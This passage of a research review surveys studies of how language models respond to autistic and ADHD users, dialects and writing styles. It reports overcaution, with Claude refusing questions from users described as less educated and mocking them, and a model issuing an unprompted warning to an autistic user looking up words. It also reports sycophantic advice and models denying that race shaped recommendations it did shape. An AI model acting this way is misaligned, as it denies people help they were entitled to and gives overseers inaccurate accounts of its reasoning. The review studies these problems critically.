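A model's output can also reflect expectations about autistic people that don't depend on how anyone writes. In *Exploring Implicit Perspectives on Autism in Large Language Models Through Multi-Agent Simulations*, Park, Beltran and colleagues (2026) looked for such expectations by having the smaller model GPT-4o-mini play four college students who had to agree on a topic and format for a group assignment and hand it in by 5 p.m. In each simulation, the researchers added the word "autistic" to one student's list of traits, and the other three knew about it. They ran 30 simulations with each student in the autistic role, or 120 in total. After every conversation between two students, GPT-4o-mini answered questions on behalf of each student.

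When asked whether they had run into difficulties with the other student, without any mention of autism, non-autistic students reported difficulties in 58% of conversations with an autistic partner and 43% of those with a non-autistic one. In response to other questions, which did mention autism, they reported treating the autistic student differently because of it 77% of the time. The autistic students hardly noticed, rating how differently they were treated at 2.2 out of 10 on average and how well they were treated at 9.2.

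In the written answers, the non-autistic students were responsible for making the collaboration succeed. They checked on the autistic student's progress, broke ideas down and showed patience, which one answer called "often necessary" with someone on the autism spectrum. The autistic students became anxious or overwhelmed without this support, and were grateful when they got it. Park and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o-mini treats autistic people as socially dependent.

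Some of these results come from how the questions were worded. A model asked whether one student treated another differently "because of" autism will probably draw on what its training data contain about how people treat autistic classmates. The gap between 58% and 43% is stronger evidence, because the question was the same for every pair. But the same model played all four students, and the autistic one differed from the others only by a label. The simulations therefore reveal a stereotype attached to the word "autistic", but they can't show how GPT-4o-mini would interpret a direct or literal message from a user who had never mentioned autism.

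GPT-4o's answers called for the direct speaker to change in one experiment, while GPT-4o-mini's called for the non-autistic students to adapt in the other. Both sets of answers treated the autistic person, or the person with the style associated with autism, as the source of the difficulty. Park and colleagues argue that leaving all the adapting to non-autistic people is as problematic as expecting autistic people to conform, and that models should present communication as a shared responsibility. Milton argued that autistic people already do most of the adapting, so a model that calls for others to do some of it could be a step in the right direction. That depends on whether its answers reflect respect for a different style or an assumption that the autistic person can't cope, and GPT-4o-mini's answers mostly fit the latter.

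Haroon and colleagues found similar stereotypes when they asked GPT-4o to write 50 arguments between married people, choose one partner in each to be autistic, and revise the argument accordingly. It often portrayed the autistic partner as slow to see why the other was hurt. In one case it suggested that the autistic partner had broken a laptop because of overwhelming feelings. It also described autistic partners as logical and focused on solving problems, but tended to present this as a lack of emotional depth. The prompt required GPT-4o to explain at length why one person was autistic and the other was not, which practically forces a model to rely on generalisations.

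Research on hostile language comes closer to testing whether models can read a speaker's attitude. *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (Rizvi, 2025) describes AUTALIC, a collection of Reddit sentences that nine people labelled as ableist or not ableist towards autistic people. The annotators also saw the surrounding sentences, because a remark that looks harmless alone may allude to the debunked claim that vaccines cause autism. According to Haroon and colleagues' summary, leading models struggled to identify the ableist sentences and often disagreed with the annotators. The annotators also disagreed with each other about some sentences, so not all of the models' errors are clear-cut.

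### What users with autism and ADHD report

Users' accounts are useful even without measurements, because users know what they meant. *Exploring Large Language Models Through a Neurodivergent Lens* (Carik, Ping and colleagues, 2025) has the largest set of accounts that covers both autism and ADHD. The researchers collected some 55,000 posts, comments and replies about language models from 27 Reddit communities for people with autism, ADHD, social anxiety or dyslexia. They analysed 1,653 in detail, about 400 for each condition, and published paraphrases rather than quotations to protect the writers' privacy.

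One of these accounts contradicts the idea that models misread direct people. An autistic user wrote of feeling "a huge relief to know that it does not misunderstand my direct questions". The user was comparing ChatGPT with people, most of whom they found less kind. This is one person's impression, but it fits a wider pattern in the study. About 8% of the autism entries expressed appreciation for the model as a listener that doesn't judge, while only about 1.3% contained complaints that its answers were biased towards neurotypical people.

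Complaints of neurotypical bias were almost as rare in the ADHD communities, at about 1.7% of entries, and there were only a handful in each group. Gupta and Buryi nevertheless write that what appears to be the same study shows users "frequently" face excessively neurotypical answers.

Most of the users' reports are about something other than intent. One user with ADHD found ChatGPT's answers "very neurotypical" because they did not capture the user's thought process, and needed many rounds of prompting to get a usable result. Another argued that a model trained on the internet will judge from the majority's perspective, which makes it less helpful to people who think differently.

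Two other complaints come closer to a misreading. An autistic user who often looked up words with ChatGPT was frustrated to sometimes receive a standard reply about how inappropriate it was to discuss autism in certain ways. The user apparently had no hostile purpose, and if so, the model had responded to hostility that wasn't there. A user with ADHD kept getting an "unrelated response" and concluded, "maybe my wording is wrong." Carik and colleagues counted this among frustrations with prompting, which made up about 4% of the ADHD entries and 2% of the autism entries. Some of those frustrations may have been misreadings of the user's goal. People who are used to being told that they express themselves badly may well blame their own wording instead of reporting that the model misunderstood them.

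The low number of complaints is therefore weak evidence that misreading is rare. People who gave up on ChatGPT after a few bad answers are also less likely to discuss it on Reddit. The posts date from the first years after ChatGPT's release, so the praise and complaints may not apply to current models.

Many of the posts describe using a model to avoid being misread by people. Among the autism entries, interpersonal communication was the most common theme, at 35%. Within that theme, the most common use was getting the tone or intention of a message right. One autistic user said they seemed to have "a cold face" even in emails and wanted ChatGPT to adjust their tone. A user with ADHD had it refine replies to friends during heavy discussions to make them clear and hard to misunderstand. The main use among people with ADHD, though, was productivity, such as summarising long documents and breaking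 down tasks.

*I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words* (2026), which analyses 3,984 posts from Reddit, X and Tumblr about autistic users' experiences, treats this help as both a benefit and a risk. Its summary warns that ChatGPT can automate masking and displace a person's authentic identity. It also warns that the model may reinforce delusional thinking and that using it may conflict with an autistic user's sense of justice, but it does not list being misread by the model as a risk.

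*Chat feels like the most exhausting neurotypical conversation*, an undated post on a personal blog, makes a sharper complaint, that a model may take a complex question as a sign that the user is overwhelmed and respond with encouragement and reassurance. A blog post can't establish how often this happens, but if it does, the model has attributed to the user a feeling they don't have. *DRInQ* found the same kind of error when models gave too much weight to a detail.

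### Autistic workers and two advisers

In *It's the only thing I can trust*, Jang and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-4 with a human adviser. Eleven autistic workers typed their own questions about communication at work to Paprika, which was GPT-4, and Pepper, a graduate student with three years of work experience. The researchers led participants to believe that both were chatbots so that they would feel free to criticise them.

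All eleven had found it hard to get clear instructions at work, and they described colleagues and supervisors who judged them for asking. One said that people thought she needed "more hand-holding" when she asked for specifics, but that she only needed a better description of the task. Her account fits de Marchena and colleagues' remarks on how non-autistic people interpret clarifying questions.

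Nine of the eleven preferred GPT-4. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated how well it had understood them at 6.05 on average, against 4.75 for the graduate student. The model's first replies were longer and faster than the student's, so for the last five participants Jang and colleagues matched the length and speed of its replies to the student's. The gap in perceived understanding did not shrink for those five, whose ratings averaged 6.11 for GPT-4 and 4.22 for the student.

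Participants rated how well they felt understood, and their comments suggest that presentation influenced the ratings. Nine liked GPT-4's use of lists and detailed descriptions, which contributed to their impression that it had understood them. Four liked its conversational tone, including openings such as "Certainly!", which made their questions seem welcome. Nobody checked whether the answers matched what the participants had wanted to know. The student was not a professional adviser, though a practitioner had given some guidance beforehand, so the result doesn't show that GPT-4 would beat an experienced job coach.

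A counsellor who runs a job-training programme for autistic students later read the conversations. She found much of GPT-4's advice close to her own, and called one answer "great, actually, perfect". Her doubts concerned advice that assumed neurotypical habits. GPT-4 told one participant to start by being approachable. To many neurotypical people that means eye contact and open body language, which an autistic person may find hard to interpret or do. It also recommended embracing one's unique qualities, although some autistic people have got into trouble at work for doing so. It tended to assume that a difficult conversation would go well, which left people unprepared for a supervisor who refused. These are one practitioner's doubts about the quality of the advice, and they don't show that GPT-4 misunderstood the questions.

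The clearest evidence about interpretation comes from how the two advisers handled missing information. GPT-4 tended to assume the participant's circumstances and answer at once, while the student often asked follow-up questions first. Jang and colleagues use this difference to explain why seven participants felt that GPT-4 understood their requests better, while two felt strongly that the student did. Seven participants were put off by the student's questions and the extra exchanges they caused. Four worried that GPT-4's advice might not apply to them because it had assumed their circumstances without asking.

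## How writing style alone changes a model's response

A user whose blunt message gets a poor answer can't tell whether the bluntness caused it, because the model might have answered a gentler version just as badly. Researchers can test this by sending a model the same message in two styles and comparing the responses.

The method comes from sociolinguistics, where researchers call it the "matched guise". In a 1999 experiment, a man who spoke three dialects telephoned the same landlords in each one, so they had only his speech to judge him by. In mostly white areas, he got far fewer appointments when he used African American or Chicano English than when he used standard American English.

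If autistic users got worse answers than other users, their writing style might be the reason, but they might also have asked about different topics or asked harder questions. A researcher can rule out these other explanations by changing only the wording of a prompt. This method is less realistic, though, because it shows what a style does by itself and not how a group of people fares overall.

The method can also mislead. A model may answer the same message differently when asked twice, so some differences between its answers to the two versions would have appeared even without the rewording. Rewording a message can also change its meaning. For example, adding "maybe" to "I have a fever" makes the patient's report less certain.

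### Dialect and hidden prejudice

*Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to language models. It used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each paired with a translation into standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up", and its translation begins "I am so happy". The models completed a sentence about what a person who says such a thing tends to be like, and the prompts didn't mention race.

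GPT-4 associated African American English most strongly with the words "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When Hofmann and colleagues asked it about African Americans by name, its top five adjectives were all positive. They also tested models on hypothetical trials in which the defendant's tweet was the only evidence. Across the models, the conviction rate was 68.7% for tweets in African American English and 62.1% for tweets in standard English. Some of the tweets had no matching translation in the other dialect, so topic may account for part of the gap, though the researchers report consistent results with and without matching.

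Larger models understood the dialect better but showed more of this hidden prejudice. Training with human feedback made the models' open statements about African Americans more favourable but had no clear effect on the hidden associations. A developer who checked only a model's open statements about a group would therefore have missed the prejudice.

Those models are now old, but later studies have found prejudice against the dialect in newer ones. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small OpenAI model rate pairs of tweets, each with one version in African American English, on 12 traits, including politeness and rudeness. All three models rated the African American English versions as less polite and ruder. The differences were mostly small to moderate when a model was given one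 tweet at a time, and generally larger when it was given both versions together. An assistant is usually given only the version the user wrote, so the smaller differences are more relevant here.

The audit *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) also tested how models interpret a writer's feelings. Six open-weight models labelled tweets as positive, negative or neutral. Depending on the model, the label changed for 15% to 53% of tweets when another model translated them from African American English into standard English. The translation may have altered the meaning of some tweets. But even among those translated well, the label changed about 13% of the time for Gemma-3, the model whose labels changed least among those listed.

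In *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, Abdullah and Orji (2026) give a reason not to treat every such difference as prejudice. They compared four varieties of English in ten open-weight models, using adjectives that matter when someone chooses a tenant, neighbour or roommate. Compared with standard American English, negative adjectives were roughly 17% more likely after African American English, 13% more likely after Nigerian Pidgin, and about 15% less likely after Nigerian Standard English, the formal variety. As a check, they replaced the dialects with trivial differences, such as whether a person likes red or blue. These also shifted the adjectives, and the dialect effects were only modestly larger.

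Some of the shifts also contradicted each other. After Nigerian Pidgin, both "loud" and "quiet" became more likely descriptions of a roommate. Abdullah and Orji suggest that the models were partly reacting to unfamiliar text. They measured perplexity, which is high when a model has trouble predicting a text, and found that varieties with higher perplexity got more negative adjectives. The correlation was 0.92, but it is based on only four varieties. If unfamiliarity is part of the cause, any unusual style could make a model's judgments less reliable, even if the model has learned no stereotype about people who write that way.

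### Hesitant, emotional and mistyped messages

Differences between answers are easier to judge when the questions are medical, because clinicians can say what the advice should have been. For *The Medium is the Message* (2025), Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues took about 200 messages to doctors, some from Reddit and some written for a cancer dataset, and changed each in nine ways. Two changes swapped or removed the patient's gender, and the other seven altered only style or typing. Four models, including GPT-4 and Llama-3-70B, answered every version. The researchers recorded whether each answer advised the patient to manage at home, see a clinician, or get a test or other resource.

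They also gave the models the original messages again, to see how often the advice changed when the message had not. The table shows how much more often the advice about managing at home changed after each alteration than it did with the original messages. The last column covers the most worrying change, from advising against managing at home to advising it, in cases where clinicians had advised against it.

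| Change to the message | Advice about managing at home changed | Wrongly switched to managing at home |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional wording ("wow", "really") | +12.9 points | +5.9 points |
| Hesitant wording ("maybe", "sort of") | +9.8 | +2.3 |
| Typing errors | +7.0 | +1.8 |
| Added exclamation marks | +6.8 | +3.1 |
| Extra spaces | +6.4 | +3.1 |
| All lower case | +6.0 | +4.6 |
| All capitals | +5.4 | +2.9 |

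Emotional wording made the advice least reliable, but even typing in lower case reduced its reliability. A doctor could arguably learn something about the patient from hesitant or emotional wording, but not from extra spaces.

The effects were smaller for the other two kinds of advice. Compared with repetition, typing errors changed advice about seeing a clinician by 3.1 points more and advice about tests and other resources by 0.9 points more.

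Gourabathina and colleagues also tested the models' diagnoses on 1,333 written cases, some presented as conversations between a patient and a doctor. Typing errors lowered accuracy by about 7 percentage points, and capital letters, extra spaces and a change of the patient's gender lowered it by similar amounts. The models seem to have been sensitive to changes in the text generally, rather than to typing errors in particular. The researchers draw a similar conclusion, and warn that their results don't show that a given change will reliably shift the advice in one direction.

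In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) gave original and altered messages to 36 medical students and four models to see whether people are as sensitive to wording as models are. They conclude that hesitant and emotional wording affected the models' decisions more than the students'. If they are right, the rewording can't have changed the medical content much, because the students would have reacted to that too.

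However, the evidence for this comparison is weaker than it looks. The researchers measured stability by mutual information, which is how much knowing the answer to one version helps predict the answer to the other, and this can't be high when the answers hardly vary. The models almost never advised managing at home and almost always recommended a test or other resource, so they would have scored close to zero on those questions even if rewording had never changed an answer. The students were also easier to sway with summaries. They recommended managing at home over 30% more often when they read a model's summary of a case instead of the original, while the models' advice stayed much the same.

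### Plainer questions to newer models

*MIRA*, a benchmark by Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), tests the most recent models in this research. It puts 60 low-risk medical questions to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3.6-Plus and Llama 3.3 70B, in English and Chinese. Each question has a well-structured version with correct medical terms and a less technical, less structured version. Xu and colleagues also varied whether the wording was formal or colloquial.

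The five models answered every question, and two medically trained reviewers found no factual errors in a sample of 230 answers. But answers to the less technical questions left out more key information and gave fewer concrete next steps. The effect was small, about 0.1 points on a five-point scale, but consistent across all the models. Whether the wording was formal or colloquial made almost no difference.

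The scoring did not penalise plain language, so the gap is not only due to models matching users' simpler wording. But the technical versions also included clearer details, and specific questions tend to get fuller answers from anyone. The benchmark probably measures a mixture of style and clarity.

*It's How You Ask* (2026) found a comparable effect on tone. Prompts with features associated with women's writing, such as hedges, tag questions and expressive adjectives, drew simpler and less formal responses than prompts in a style associated with men. Matching the prompt's complexity did not fully explain the difference. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) reports that models also varied their factual answers with social markers in the user's language, even when the correct answer was the same for everyone.

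These results suggest that newer models still respond to style, but that the effects can be modest. No study covered here repeats the typing-error experiment on models from 2026, so it is unclear whether errors such as a missing capital letter affect current assistants as much as they affected the earlier models.

### Users described as less educated or less fluent

A model might respond to style directly, or it might infer from the style what kind of person is writing and adjust its answer to that person. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) tested only whether models adjust their answers to the person. They placed a short biography of the user before each of 1,817 multiple-choice questions and left the question unchanged. Some biographies described people with little education or people who were not native English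 speakers.

On questions about common misconceptions, GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3-8B all did significantly worse for users described in either of these ways. On science questions, the drop was clear only for Claude. Claude also refused to answer almost 11% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% without a biography. The other two models refused no more often than usual.

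When Claude refused less educated users, its reply was condescending or mocking 44% of the time, and sometimes imitated broken English. In one refusal it told the user that the terminology seemed to be outside their experience of life in a small village. It had answered the same questions correctly for other users, so it didn't lack the knowledge. *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (2026) similarly found that stating the user's identity changed the answers of a newer model, Llama 3.3 70B, while its underlying knowledge stayed comparable.

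People rarely introduce themselves like this before a science question, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that the biographies, most of which a model wrote, may be caricatures. The experiment shows what could go wrong if a model drew such conclusions from someone's writing, but it can't show that a misspelt or ungrammatical question has the same effect as a biography.

### Autistic writing mistaken for a machine's

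Direct evidence on autistic people's writing comes from a different kind of software, detectors that estimate how likely it is that a machine wrote a passage. Many teachers use them to check students' work. Earlier research found that they flag non-native English writers too often. Autistic writers, including a professor accused of using AI to write emails, have reported the same problem.

Chambers and Kelley tested these reports on 59,947 Reddit posts, each by a different author and at least 1,000 characters long. The posts came from 13 forums about autism, where most writers say they are autistic, and from 12 general forums with similar personal stories and requests for advice. They ran the posts through a detector that OpenAI released in 2019 to recognise text from its early model GPT-2.

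The detector flagged 1.9% of the likely-autistic posts and 1.5% of the general ones as machine-written. After adjusting for length, date and several features of the text, Chambers and Kelley found that the likely-autistic posts had 25% higher odds of being flagged. To remove the effect of length, they repeated the test on the 33,216 posts with more than 300 words, cutting each to 300. The rates were then 1.7% and 1.2%, and the adjusted odds were 50% higher for the likely-autistic posts.

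That is about five extra false alarms per thousand posts. The difference would matter more to a student who hands in dozens of essays, because a single accusation can do serious harm.

The gap in false alarms between the likely-autistic and general posts doesn't fit the usual explanation, which is that flagged writing resembles machine-written text in its low perplexity and little variation in sentence length. The likely-autistic posts scored about the same as the general posts on both measures, or slightly higher, even though people often describe autistic writing as formulaic. Lower perplexity made a post more likely to be flagged in the first test but not in the second, and variation in sentence length made no significant difference in either. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for both measures.

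The posts' topics might explain this result instead, because a detector could react to them without reacting to style. The study compared groups rather than matched messages, and people on autism forums write about diagnosis, sensory problems and social rules more than other people do. The researchers also removed posts that mentioned autism from the general group, which widened the difference in topic.

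Forum membership is also a rough substitute for a diagnosis, since some people on the autism forums aren't autistic and some on the general forums are. Chambers and Kelley suspect that this mixing hid part of the true gap. That would be right if style caused the gap, but if topic caused it, the true effect of autistic style could be smaller than the one they measured, or zero.

Results from a single 2019 detector are weak evidence about newer detectors and even weaker evidence about chat assistants, which perform a different task. The study also had no separate group of people with ADHD.

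### What carries over to autistic and ADHD users

The results on typing errors and lower case apply to anyone who writes that way. If people with ADHD more often send messages without rereading them, which these studies did not measure, they would be affected more often. Autistic people who write in African American English face whatever prejudice models have against the dialect, whether or not their autism shows in their writing.

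The dialect findings are a poor guide to how models treat autistic styles in general. Hofmann and colleagues found that a general bias against departures from standard English could not adequately explain their results. Abdullah and Orji found different stereotypes for different dialects, such as "shady" for African American English and "foreign" for Nigerian Pidgin. A stereotype about blunt or very detailed writing would need its own test. Unfamiliarity might affect how models respond to any unusual style, but the likely-autistic Reddit posts were hardly less predictable than the others, so there is little reason to expect unfamiliarity to cause trouble with that kind of writing.

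Register had a small effect in Xu and colleagues' benchmark, which is mildly reassuring for people who write formally. The effect of terseness is harder to judge because the benchmark included bare questions and questions with a polite opening, but the main statistical analysis did not compare the two. In *It's How You Ask*, hedged prompts got less sophisticated replies, so terse users might benefit from leaving out hedges if that result applies to them. But a terse message may also leave out details that the model needs.

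Researchers have studied long and digressive messages the least. Gourabathina and colleagues cite earlier research in which irrelevant context distracted models. In Xu and colleagues' English questions, adding a remark such as "I know you are not a doctor" made the answers very slightly less detailed. Neither result is much evidence of how models respond when a user covers three topics before making a request.

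None of these studies measured whether a model correctly inferred what the writer meant. In the medical experiments, the patient wants advice in every version, so a worse answer doesn't necessarily mean the model misread the patient. The ratings of rudeness and feeling come closer to measuring this, because a model that rates the same remark as ruder in one dialect has probably misjudged someone's attitude. But the people who wrote the tweets never said what their attitude was, so the ratings can't be checked against it.

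Matched messages also work less well for bluntness than for spelling. Adding "just curious" to "Why did you delete that paragraph?" makes the question gentler, but it also indicates that the user wants a reason. A model that explains the cut when the phrase is there and restores the paragraph when it isn't may be using that information sensibly. To test bluntness fairly, researchers would need blunt and gentle messages from people who say they wanted the same thing.

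## What changes when a user discloses autism or ADHD

A user could tell the assistant that they are autistic before asking "Why did you delete that paragraph?" In the invented example with two groups of users, a model that was given each user's group made far fewer mistakes with the smaller group. Disclosure could help in the same way if it led the model to drop a default that suits most people but not this user. Two findings suggest that disclosure may help. GPT-4o was less critical of literal replies when the prompt mentioned autism, and in the larger diffusion-chain experiment, listeners reported better rapport when they knew one another's diagnostic status.

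A disclosure could also replace the default with a stereotype. *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, a study by Caleb Wohn and colleagues, describes an earlier test in which a user wrote "I'm an autistic dad" and the model replied "I'm sorry to hear that," as if to bad news, though the message contained no complaint.

Researchers have measured how disclosing autism or ADHD changes a model's advice, its tone and the quality of its help. No study appears to have tested whether disclosure helps the model work out what a user means.

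### Twelve stereotypes as questions

Wohn and colleagues tested whether models apply stereotypes about autistic people to users who disclose autism. They collected 12 stereotypes from earlier research, including that autistic people are introverted, obsessive, dangerous, honest or uninterested in romance. For each, they wrote a dilemma ending in "Should I do A or B?" In the introversion dilemma, a user who feels drained after a long day asks whether to rest or to join co-workers for drinks and bond with the team.

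Six models then wrote 20 variations of each dilemma, which made 120 per stereotype. The same models answered them: Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o mini, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-235B. They had to choose A or B and give a reason. Each model answered every dilemma ten times in each of four conditions:

- The user states the stereotypical trait, for example that they are introverted or shy.
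- The user states the opposite trait, for example that they are outgoing.
- The user states that they are autistic.
- The user states none of these things.

This produced about 345,000 answers. Comparing the first two conditions shows how much a stated trait changes the advice, and comparing the last two shows how much disclosing autism changes it. Wohn and colleagues measured each change as a "gap". They took the percentage of the time a model recommended an option in each condition, then divided the difference by the larger percentage. If a model recommends an option 5% of the time in one condition and 10% in the other, the gap is 0.5.

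Stating a trait significantly changed the advice in 64 of the 72 combinations of model and stereotype, so most of the dilemmas depended on the trait they were meant to test. Disclosing autism significantly changed the advice in 36 of the 72.

Plain percentages are easier to compare than gaps, because the size of a gap depends on which option is counted. Gemini recommended a familiar favourite over something new 64% of the time without disclosure and 95% of the time with it, a gap of 0.33. For the same answers, the gap is 0.86 if we count recommendations to try something new, which fell from 36% to 5%.

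### More cautious advice

Answers changed most in dilemmas about social events and new experiences, and less in dilemmas about dating and conflict. The table gives the share of answers that recommended the more cautious option, without and with a disclosure of autism, calculated from Wohn and colleagues' published counts.

| Model | Decline an invitation | Stick with a favourite | Avoid dating | Avoid a confrontation |
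|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 16% → 74% | 62% → 93% | 39% → 57% | 35% → 48% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 34% → 61% | 20% → 73% | 24% → 30% | 33% → 43% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 40% → 74% | 64% → 95% | 29% → 33% | 39% → 44% |
| GPT-4o mini | 37% → 77% | 59% → 94% | 29% → 46% | 45% → 42% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 40% → 84% | 24% → 79% | 49% → 69% | 32% → 36% |
| Qwen3-235B | 44% → 75% | 23% → 60% | 33% → 40% | 34% → 44% |

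Claude's advice on invitations changed most. It recommended declining in 186 of 1,200 answers (15.5%) when the user did not disclose autism, and in 892 of 1,200 (74.3%) when they did. Across all six models, the share rose from 35% to 74%.

Every change in the table is statistically significant except Gemini's on dating and GPT-4o mini's on confrontation. But the tests treated ten answers to the same dilemma as independent, so the smallest changes are less certain than the tests suggest.

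Disclosure sometimes made the advice more assertive instead of more timid. GPT-4o mini, Qwen and DeepSeek became more likely to tell the user to push for an unusual idea in a group project. GPT-4o mini and Gemini became more likely to tell the user to demand that a co-worker stop an annoying habit. In dilemmas about honesty, meanness and intelligence, disclosure made little difference.

The effect is probably smaller in ordinary use than in the experiment. The prompt began with "I have the following attribute", which suggests that the attribute should affect the answer. The models also had to pick one of two options, so they couldn't suggest a compromise such as going for an hour and leaving early. Some of the people interviewed later found this forced choice unrealistic. The dilemmas were written by models, and all six models tested are well behind current ones.

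### How much of the shift comes from stereotypes

The simplest explanation for the advice on invitations is that the models treated "autistic" as another word for "introverted". If so, disclosing autism should change the advice most in the same dilemmas where stating introversion does. Wohn and colleagues tested this by correlating the two changes across the 120 dilemmas for each stereotype. A correlation of 1 would mean that the changes rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 would mean that they have no linear relationship.

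Some correlations were fairly high, such as 0.55 for Claude on introversion and 0.77 for GPT-4o mini on creativity. But each model's average across the stereotypes was low, ranging from 0.01 for Qwen to 0.33 for DeepSeek. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, so even 0.33 corresponds to only about 11%. Wohn and colleagues conclude that stereotypes explain only part of the effect of disclosure.

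The conclusion is probably right, but low correlations are weak support for it. Ten answers per condition give only a rough estimate of each gap, and random error pulls correlations towards zero. The averages also include stereotypes such as honesty, for which disclosure made so little difference that there was hardly anything to correlate.

Claude recommended declining the invitation 74% of the time when the user said they were autistic, and 56% of the time when the user said they were introverted. "Autistic" also had a stronger effect than "introverted" in four of the other models, and the two had equal effects in Gemini. Introversion alone therefore can't account for the advice.

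The stereotype explanation fits the dilemmas about confrontation less well. Wohn and colleagues list "dangerous" among the stereotypes that most models applied to autistic users. But describing the user as dangerous made Llama and DeepSeek more likely to recommend confronting someone, while disclosing autism made them less likely to.

Wohn and colleagues suggest two other causes. The models may be more cautious with anyone whose message mentions a condition, or they may give the answer an autistic person would supposedly like to hear. The second is a form of sycophancy, in which a model favours agreement over good advice. The experiment can't separate these causes, and both could contribute.

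### Affirming or infantilising

A change in advice isn't necessarily harmful, so Wohn and colleagues showed examples to 11 autistic adults in the United States. Each participant saw three charts of how disclosure had shifted the models' choices, then three pairs of free-form answers written with and without a disclosure. The researchers had picked the examples, and two participants never used language models.

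Participants disagreed, sometimes about the same answer. When a model discouraged a user from asking someone out, one participant was furious and said such advice could really harm a person, while another thought it made sense in the circumstances. One welcomed caution because they did not want to be "pushed into something that would lead to burnout". Another said about the same caution, "it's keeping you safe. It's not helping you be you." Several found the answers infantilising. One pointed out that the models praised neurotypical users for standing out but urged autistic users to blend in.

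Many participants liked that the answers to autistic users were more specific and suggested concrete things to do. Some found the answers colder, and one asked whether the model was writing for Spock, the unemotional character in *Star Trek*.

Some participants judged the advice more kindly after reading the model's reasons. One had assumed the reasoning would be condescending and was surprised that it concerned the autistic person's comfort. But a model's stated reason may not be what produced its answer. Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024), in *Stereotype or Personalization?*, asked seven models to recommend universities and neighbourhoods to users of different races. For users who weren't white, the recommendations leaned significantly towards places with more people of the user's race, even when the model denied that race had influenced its answer.

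### Profiles and explicit instructions

Gupta and Buryi tested two newer models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and included ADHD. Their benchmark, NDBench, has 24 prompts and measures, among other things, how much answers encourage masking, which research has linked to poorer mental health. In one prompt, the user's boss keeps telling them to "read the room" in meetings, and the user asks how to force themselves to act more normal.

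Gupta and Buryi invented four profiles, for a user with ADHD, an autistic user, a dyslexic user, and a user with both autism and ADHD. Two models answered 24 prompts for each profile, once with no background information, once with the profile, and once with the profile and four instructions, which made 576 answers. Two language models then scored each answer from 0 to 4 for how strongly it encouraged masking.

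| | No background | Profile only | Profile and instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| GPT-5 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.50 |

The profile alone barely changed the scores, while the instructions cut them by 44% for Claude and 36% for GPT-5. These cuts were less than 0.3 points on the four-point scale because the scores were already low. One instruction tells the model not to advise masking, so the improvement mostly shows that the models followed that instruction.

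The profile's small effect is more informative, because each profile described the user's traits and preferences as well as naming a neurotype. The profiles did change other features of the answers. Words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" fell from about two per answer to fewer than one in every two answers, and the answers had more headings. But the profiles also stated how the user liked answers to be formatted, so these changes may have had little to do with the diagnosis.

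The results are less solid than the precise scores suggest, because the paper reports some figures inconsistently. Gupta and Buryi measure agreement between their two judging models with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The alpha for masking is 0.835 in the text but 0.808 in the table. The alpha for how well answers acknowledged the user's experience is 0.735 in the text but 0.700 in the table. All four values exceed their minimum of 0.67, so the discrepancy doesn't affect their main conclusion. But the masking scores with instructions also differ between passages, one of which gives them as 0.29 and 0.40.

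The judging models did not agree reliably on whether answers were infantilising or relied on stereotypes, so the low scores on these measures can't support Gupta and Buryi's argument that models are not broadly patronising towards neurodivergent users. No neurodivergent people rated the answers. The published averages also combine all four profiles, so the effect of disclosing ADHD alone can't be determined from them.

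A model may also misread the user even when its masking score is lower. With instructions, both models told the user with the demanding boss that the goal wasn't to act normal, and offered a way to work out what the boss meant. This might be a relief to someone exhausted by masking, but if the user had decided to act normal in meetings to keep their job, the model would have replaced their goal with a different one.

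Disclosing a condition might also affect how well a model does unrelated tasks. Yildirim (2026), in *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, added a short biography to requests for harmless multi-step tasks. With an ordinary biography about work and hobbies, GPT-5.2 scored 55.7% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 50.7%. When the biography also included "I have a mental health condition", they scored 51.9% and 44.6%. But the ordinary biography had already lowered both scores by more than the added sentence did, and Yildirim cautions that the effects of disclosure were modest and not consistently reliable. The added sentence didn't name a specific condition, so the result is a reason to repeat the test with autism and ADHD but doesn't predict the outcome.

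### Adaptation and stereotyping

Suppose a user writes, "I'm autistic. My team is going for drinks tonight and I'm tired. Should I go?" The assistant could respond to the disclosure in several ways:

- It recommends staying at home because social events drain autistic people.
- It says that if noise is a problem for the user, they could go early, before the bar fills up, and leave after an hour.
- It recommends staying at home because the user said last week that the previous team night had left them unable to work the next day.

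The first answer is stereotyping, because it assigns the user a trait based on a label and makes the decision for them. The second is fair adaptation, because it uses the disclosure to raise something that may matter and lets the user judge whether it applies. The third gives the same advice as the first but bases it on what this user has said, so the advice alone doesn't show whether a model is stereotyping.

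One test would be to pair the disclosure with information that contradicts the stereotype. If a user wrote "I'm autistic and I love nights out with my team" and the model still recommended staying at home, it would be giving the label more weight than the user's stated preference. Wohn and colleagues tested disclosures and traits separately, never together, so their results don't show how often this happens.

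The six models recommended declining an invitation about three quarters of the time, but nobody has shown that about three quarters of tired autistic people would be better off declining. A defender of the first answer could argue that if most autistic people find bars exhausting, a model that knows nothing else about the user will be right more often by assuming that this one does too. But even a true average can be a poor guide to one person's life. As one of the interviewees said of such advice, "It takes a statistic and smears it across everybody".

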